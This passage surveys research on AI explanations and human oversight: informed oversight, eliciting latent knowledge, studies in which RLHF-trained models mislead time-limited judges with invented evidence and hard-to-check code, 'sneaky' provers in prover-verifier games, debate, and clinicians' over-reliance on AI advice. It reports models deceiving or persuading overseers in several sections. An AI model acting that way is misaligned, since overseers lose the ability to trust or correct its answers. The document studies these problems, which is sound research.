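Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the two terms can conflict. Suppose a disguised copy looks like a 9 out of 10, and the best original story the system can write is a 7. Admitting that a story is a copy provides 3 units of information but lowers the evaluation to 0. Explaining an original story provides only 1 unit because there is less to reveal.

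| Bonus | Copy, no explanation | Copy with confession | Original with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 9 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| $k=3$ | 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $k=4$ | 9 | 0 + 12 = 12 | 7 + 4 = 11 |

If the bonus for confessing is small, the system does best by copying and keeping quiet, and if it is large, by copying in order to have something to confess. A bonus in between makes original work the best choice, but its size would differ from task to task, and an overseer who can't recognise copies can't work it out.

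Saunders suggests two changes. The overseer evaluates each output before reading its explanation, but uses what she has learned from earlier explanations. She also rewards only information that is new to her. A confessed copy then earns 9 + 3 = 12 the first time (with $k=1$). If she learned from the confession how to recognise such copies, the next one earns nothing for either quality or the confession, so the system has no incentive to copy again.

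This removes the conflict, but Saunders lists several drawbacks. Each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, which makes explaining harder to learn. The system may also be able to carry out a trick long before it can explain it well, and until then the overseer can't detect the problem. The method does nothing about tricks whose explanations don't help her recognise them next time. Even when it works, she has to be fooled by each kind of trick at least once, which does little harm if the result is a plagiarised story but could do a great deal if it is a plan that affects a whole city.

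### Asking a system what it knows

By December 2021 Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, working on how to align future machine-learning systems with human interests (Filan, 2021). That month the centre published a version of the problem that it called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information that a system has and uses but does not include in its output.

The centre's main example is a vault that holds a diamond. A trained model, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft somewhere in its internal activity, even though the forecast shows a diamond.

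People need to understand an *outcome* to say whether they want it, but they often don't need to understand the *mechanism* that brings it about. Anyone can understand whether the diamond is still there, even if the owner may be unable to understand how the thief got in. The manager with the emergency-department plan could reject it after learning that frail patients would stay away, even if the reason lay in a scheduling system too complicated to follow. True answers to a few ordinary questions might therefore be enough for an overseer, without a full explanation.

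It is difficult to train a system to give them. The proposal is to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions about the vault. People supply the answers for cases they feel sure about, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. At least two very different reporters would match. One, the *direct translator*, reports what the predictor's activity represents. The other, the *human simulator*, works out what a person looking at the picture would believe and gives that as its answer.

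| Case | Diamond | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | present | present | present | present |
| Clumsy theft | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Theft with photograph | missing | present | missing | present |

The two reporters differ only where people are wrong, which is where the owner most needs help. If ten of 1,000 training cases are thefts hidden by a photograph, the direct translator agrees with people on 990 cases and the human simulator agrees with them on all 1,000, so training would favour the human simulator. Removing every doubtful case would at best leave the two reporters tied, so collecting more human judgements of the same kind does not help.

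This argument shows that good results in training do not guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest one. If both reporters fit the data, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn, and that could vary between systems. The activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained in 2025 are reporters of roughly this kind. One correctly named a secret word, but the researchers had chosen the word and knew the answer. To test the vault problem, researchers would need to train a reporter on labels that are sometimes wrong, and know which ones are wrong.

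### Human feedback that rewards convincing answers

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to imitate human ratings, then train a language model to get high scores from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's wrong answers harder to detect.

In the first task, models chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, models wrote a program and were rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

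The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
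| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result for programs.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent and used invented evidence that judges found more believable. Its incorrect programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so the judges relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the original collection. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of those tests, but its error was easier to find because the program was easier to read.

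### What the models and the judges could see

In 2026 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The model being trained could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the story, could not recognise it. This left almost nothing to reward except persuasive argument. After training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

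The three researchers reran the version with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories, using a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in the original set-up, which also lacked the full stories, so the missing text can't be the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the study with human judges.

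*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from researchers on the original study that many companies also cut long texts during training. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long document.

That is a reasonable description of many real overseers. The human judges could see the whole story, but they had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, which would take most people around fifteen. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to win approval from a judge who can't check its answers makes the model more persuasive. But it was supposed to represent ordinary practice, and a developer who gives the model too little information to answer correctly has made a mistake. It is also a poor test of informed oversight, where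 the system has information that the overseer lacks, because this model usually didn't have the answer either.

The programming results are more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

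Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on this model it did little better than guessing. The method may fail on deception that nobody planned, or this fairly small model may have had no internal record that its programs were wrong.

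### Training a strong model against a weak checker

Training a model only to get answers right may do nothing to make its writing clear. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first showed this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. As training went on, the model solved each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility* reports that people who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

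The researchers then trained the model, the *prover*, to convince a much smaller model, the *verifier*. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.
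3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start again with fresh copies of both models.

They wanted a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (*completeness*) and rejects every incorrect one, however cleverly a similar model has written it (*soundness*). The reward that worked best depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for attempts at the same problem:

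$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. A helpful prover gets −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution, but only −0.2 for a wrong solution with $V' = 0.2$. The reward therefore sometimes favors being convincing over being correct. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

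After several rounds, more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct, and people could check them as accurately as those the model wrote before this training. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and people caught fewer of them, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check.

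Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were poorly written, perhaps because it could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

The legible prover was also less accurate, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original figures as 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

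### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kim and Lee avoid this trade-off by using two models. The *solver* learns only to get the right answer. The *translator* rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. In their tests on a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained in the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time.

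These models were much smaller than OpenAI's. The split also may not account for the whole difference, because Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score. They did not test the translations on people and observed only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured.

Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" because its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time on new problems. But two solutions can reach the same answer by different routes, and nothing rewards the translator for following the solver's route, so its text is a post-hoc explanation. Kirchner and colleagues accept the same limit for legibility in general, since a legible solution lets a reader check the answer regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

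The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which make up about 43% of the total here. Kim and Lee recognise in their proof that in these cases the faithful translator and the sneaky one are both trying to get a wrong answer accepted. Whether they succeed then depends entirely on the verifier.

Both studies' training methods need problems with known answers, because someone has to tell the verifier which solutions are correct. An overseer who knows less than the system has no such answers for the problems that matter most. She could train the system on easier problems and hope it keeps writing checkable solutions on harder ones, but neither study tested this on problems whose answers people couldn't establish.

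### Two models arguing before a weaker judge

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) lists debate alongside prover–verifier games and *critique*, in which a model points out possible flaws in a proposed solution. Debate is a natural response to the plagiarism problem because a system that copied a story has no reason to name its source, but its opponent does. The judge can then compare the two texts.

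This works only if the opponent can find the source and the judge can follow the argument. But Christiano has pointed out that a system may know something from complicated patterns across its training data, which no short hint would reveal. An experienced doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill may be in a similar position.

Early results on debate were mixed. Kirchner and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which human-written arguments for both sides did not make time-limited judges more accurate. In a 2023 study, human judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In 2024, another group trained models only to be persuasive, and the models' debates helped both human judges and weaker models.

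Most of these studies used the same collection of stories as Wen and colleagues. The debaters had read the story and argued mainly by quoting it, and the judge could trust that the quotations were accurate. The judge could have understood the story but had no access to it. Debaters who disagreed about the design of a particle accelerator would find few quotations that settle anything.

Consultancy is also an easy method to beat, since the adviser is wrong half the time and nobody contradicts it. A more useful test is whether a judge does better with a debate than alone. *Neural interactive proofs* (2025) describes a study in which debate beat consultancy but gave "relatively limited benefit" over the judge's own performance. The researchers who ran that study suggested this was partly because they had not trained the models to debate. *Neural interactive proofs* concentrates on training models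 with such methods, and argues that the game OpenAI used has important theoretical limitations.

Debate also needs harder tests. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on helping human judges had not used subtle, misleading errors, the kind judges miss without help. Recchia and colleagues provide solutions with annotated errors for such tests, so researchers can count how many errors a judge finds alone and how many more after a debate.

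## How explanations affect the people who rely on them

The judge in a debate hears both sides, but most people who take advice from an AI system get one recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and have to decide whether to accept it. A useful explanation would help them accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called *over-reliance*. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving some people the advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation.

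### More agreement without better decisions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran an early experiment with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, and the rest saw an AI system's recommendation and its confidence. Most of those who saw the recommendation also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so participants could not get their best results just by following it.

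On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words it highlighted were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people do worse when the AI was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

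An explanation can change what people do without making them more accurate. Suppose a program gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 50. Without an explanation, people accept 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. A persuasive explanation raises both figures by 10 percentage points.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
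| Advice alone | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65 of 100 |
| Advice with explanation | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65 of 100 |

People now agree with the program in 65 cases instead of 55, but they gain five correct decisions and lose five.

The result depends on how good the advice is. If the program is right in a share $p$ of cases, and the explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount $d$, accuracy changes by

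$$pd - (1-p)d = (2p-1)\,d.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $d = 10$ points, accuracy rises by 6 points, even though the explanation has not helped anyone tell right advice from wrong. People would be even more accurate if they always followed the program's advice. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

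### When an explanation makes checking cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found conditions in which explanations do help. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

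On mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance, although the researchers had expected it to help on the 25 by 25 mazes. On 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, improved accuracy.

The researchers attribute this to how much effort the highlighting saves. A small maze is easy to solve, so it saves little. A large one takes much longer, but anyone can follow a coloured line and see whether it crosses a wall. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task unaided.

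Four further studies, which brought the total to 731 participants, varied the effort required and the rewards. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied on it about as much as with no explanation, and more than when the path was highlighted. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer adds at most 10 cents to a person's expected earnings at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people earn 10 cents in half a minute and 0.2 cents in less than a second.

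The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. The reasons given for refusing a loan rarely contain a mistake that is so easy to see. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people and AI systems do better together only to the extent that people can use them to verify the advice, and that lists of influential features typically don't make this possible. Even in a maze, a path through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, because another route might lead there, although a path with no illegal moves does prove that the exit is right.

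If checking an explanation takes too much effort, people may treat the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. That would account for much of what Bansal and colleagues saw. But explanations don't always have this effect. In the maze study, written directions did not increase over-reliance compared with advice alone. People probably find a fluent argument more impressive than a list of turns, which may explain the difference.

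### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such arguments on 320 people, who predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

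People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not change significantly. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Equal rises of 5 points would improve accuracy by only 2 points when the AI is right 70% of the time, by the formula above, and a study of this size could easily miss that improvement. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

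Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek's R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and could earn a bonus for judging correctly. The last column of the table shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

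| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

When Palod and colleagues showed people reasoning text, acceptance of right answers rose and acceptance of wrong answers stayed the same. These figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. They also recommend giving arguments on both sides, and people shown these accepted wrong answers least often. But with only about 100 wrong answers per group, the 7-point difference from showing nothing could easily be chance.

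People rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though those arguments came from a different model than the one that produced the answers. They rated R1's own reasoning text the least helpful. When people found that text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, whereas they judged 67% correctly when they found it unhelpful.

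Readers also miss omissions in an AI's reasoning much more often than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw a picture, a short scenario, and an AI's moral verdict with its reasoning. The researchers planted an error in some of the reasoning and asked everyone whether it contained one. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction, 66.3% with an invented detail, and 39.4% with a critical step left out. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses. Omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning of six real models, and the models tested as checkers often missed them too.

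A confident tone reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, without clearly changing how much they trusted the AI or agreed with it. Every group in the study saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether reading one made people trust the AI more. People who trusted the AI reported fewer errors, but this could be because finding an error lowers trust.

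*Show me the evidence* (2026) found a similar link in a fact-checking task. People who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often and used the underlying evidence less. One sceptical participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### Doctors using AI advice

Experts may benefit more because they can check more of an explanation themselves. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

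The radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, much like those who saw little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Radiologists can check a step in the reasoning against the scan, so this result fits the account based on how much effort checking takes.

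But the advice with reasoning was also correct more often, with 80% of its diagnoses right compared with 75% for the brief version. The reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the versions were equally right or wrong, although it still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often could also have made them more accurate.

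*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain for 76 dermatologists. Their accuracy, averaged over patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists and worsened those of 20. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a June 2026 review of such research, also found that explanations sometimes improved clinicians' use of advice and were sometimes linked to over-reliance.

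Training doctors to use AI does not fully protect them from its bad advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those whose version gave advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than the others.

Another approach is to tell doctors which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark score and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Like the AI's confidence in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the traffic light gave people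 some evidence about each case without requiring them to follow an argument.

### What the law requires

An explanation that does not improve decisions may still matter to someone who wants to contest a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found the company had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

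The case then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. The central requirement, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, is to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm to do this.

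Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of certain decisions and of an AI system's role in them. agentliability.eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* says that the organisation using the system, not its developer, must give the explanation, and that the right also covers decisions in which a person took part. The right applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services.

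When this right takes effect is less clear. The original date was 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone still apply from August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main rules on high-risk systems, so it may already be in force. But an organisation could argue that nobody can use the right until the high-risk rules apply. People can be confident of having this right only from December 2027.

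### Which explanations could meet the duty

Under the CJEU's wording, an explanation has to be both faithful and legible. A readable model meets both requirements most easily. A lender that decides by three rules, like those Rudin's program found for predicting arrests, can print the rules, and one that adds up points for income and late payments can print the applicant's points and total.

A lender can also test a counterfactual explanation on the model before giving it. The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) suggests that it may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. But if several changes would have reversed the decision, the lender can choose which to report. It could mention the applicant's debt and leave out that a different postcode would also have reversed the decision.

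SHAP and LIME are harder to defend as descriptions of the procedure, because their rankings can change with the method and its settings. The lender would at least have to say what its numbers measure. If a language model turned those numbers into a story, they would be easier to read but no more faithful. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which general users found such stories more convincing than the SHAP explanations alone in 93% of cases.

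If a language model made the decision itself, the reasons it gave would be weak evidence of how it decided, since they can leave out a fact that changed the answer. Training that rewards convincing answers could make such an omission harder to notice. Tracing the computation inside the model comes closer to showing how the model decided, but it requires experts and often fails.

A loan applicant can easily check a lender's claim that she missed two payments, but she can't check whether those payments determined the decision without access to the model. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, closed proceedings are possible where trade secrets prevent disclosure. A court or regulator with access to the model could then remove the missed payments from her application, rerun the model, and see whether the decision changes.
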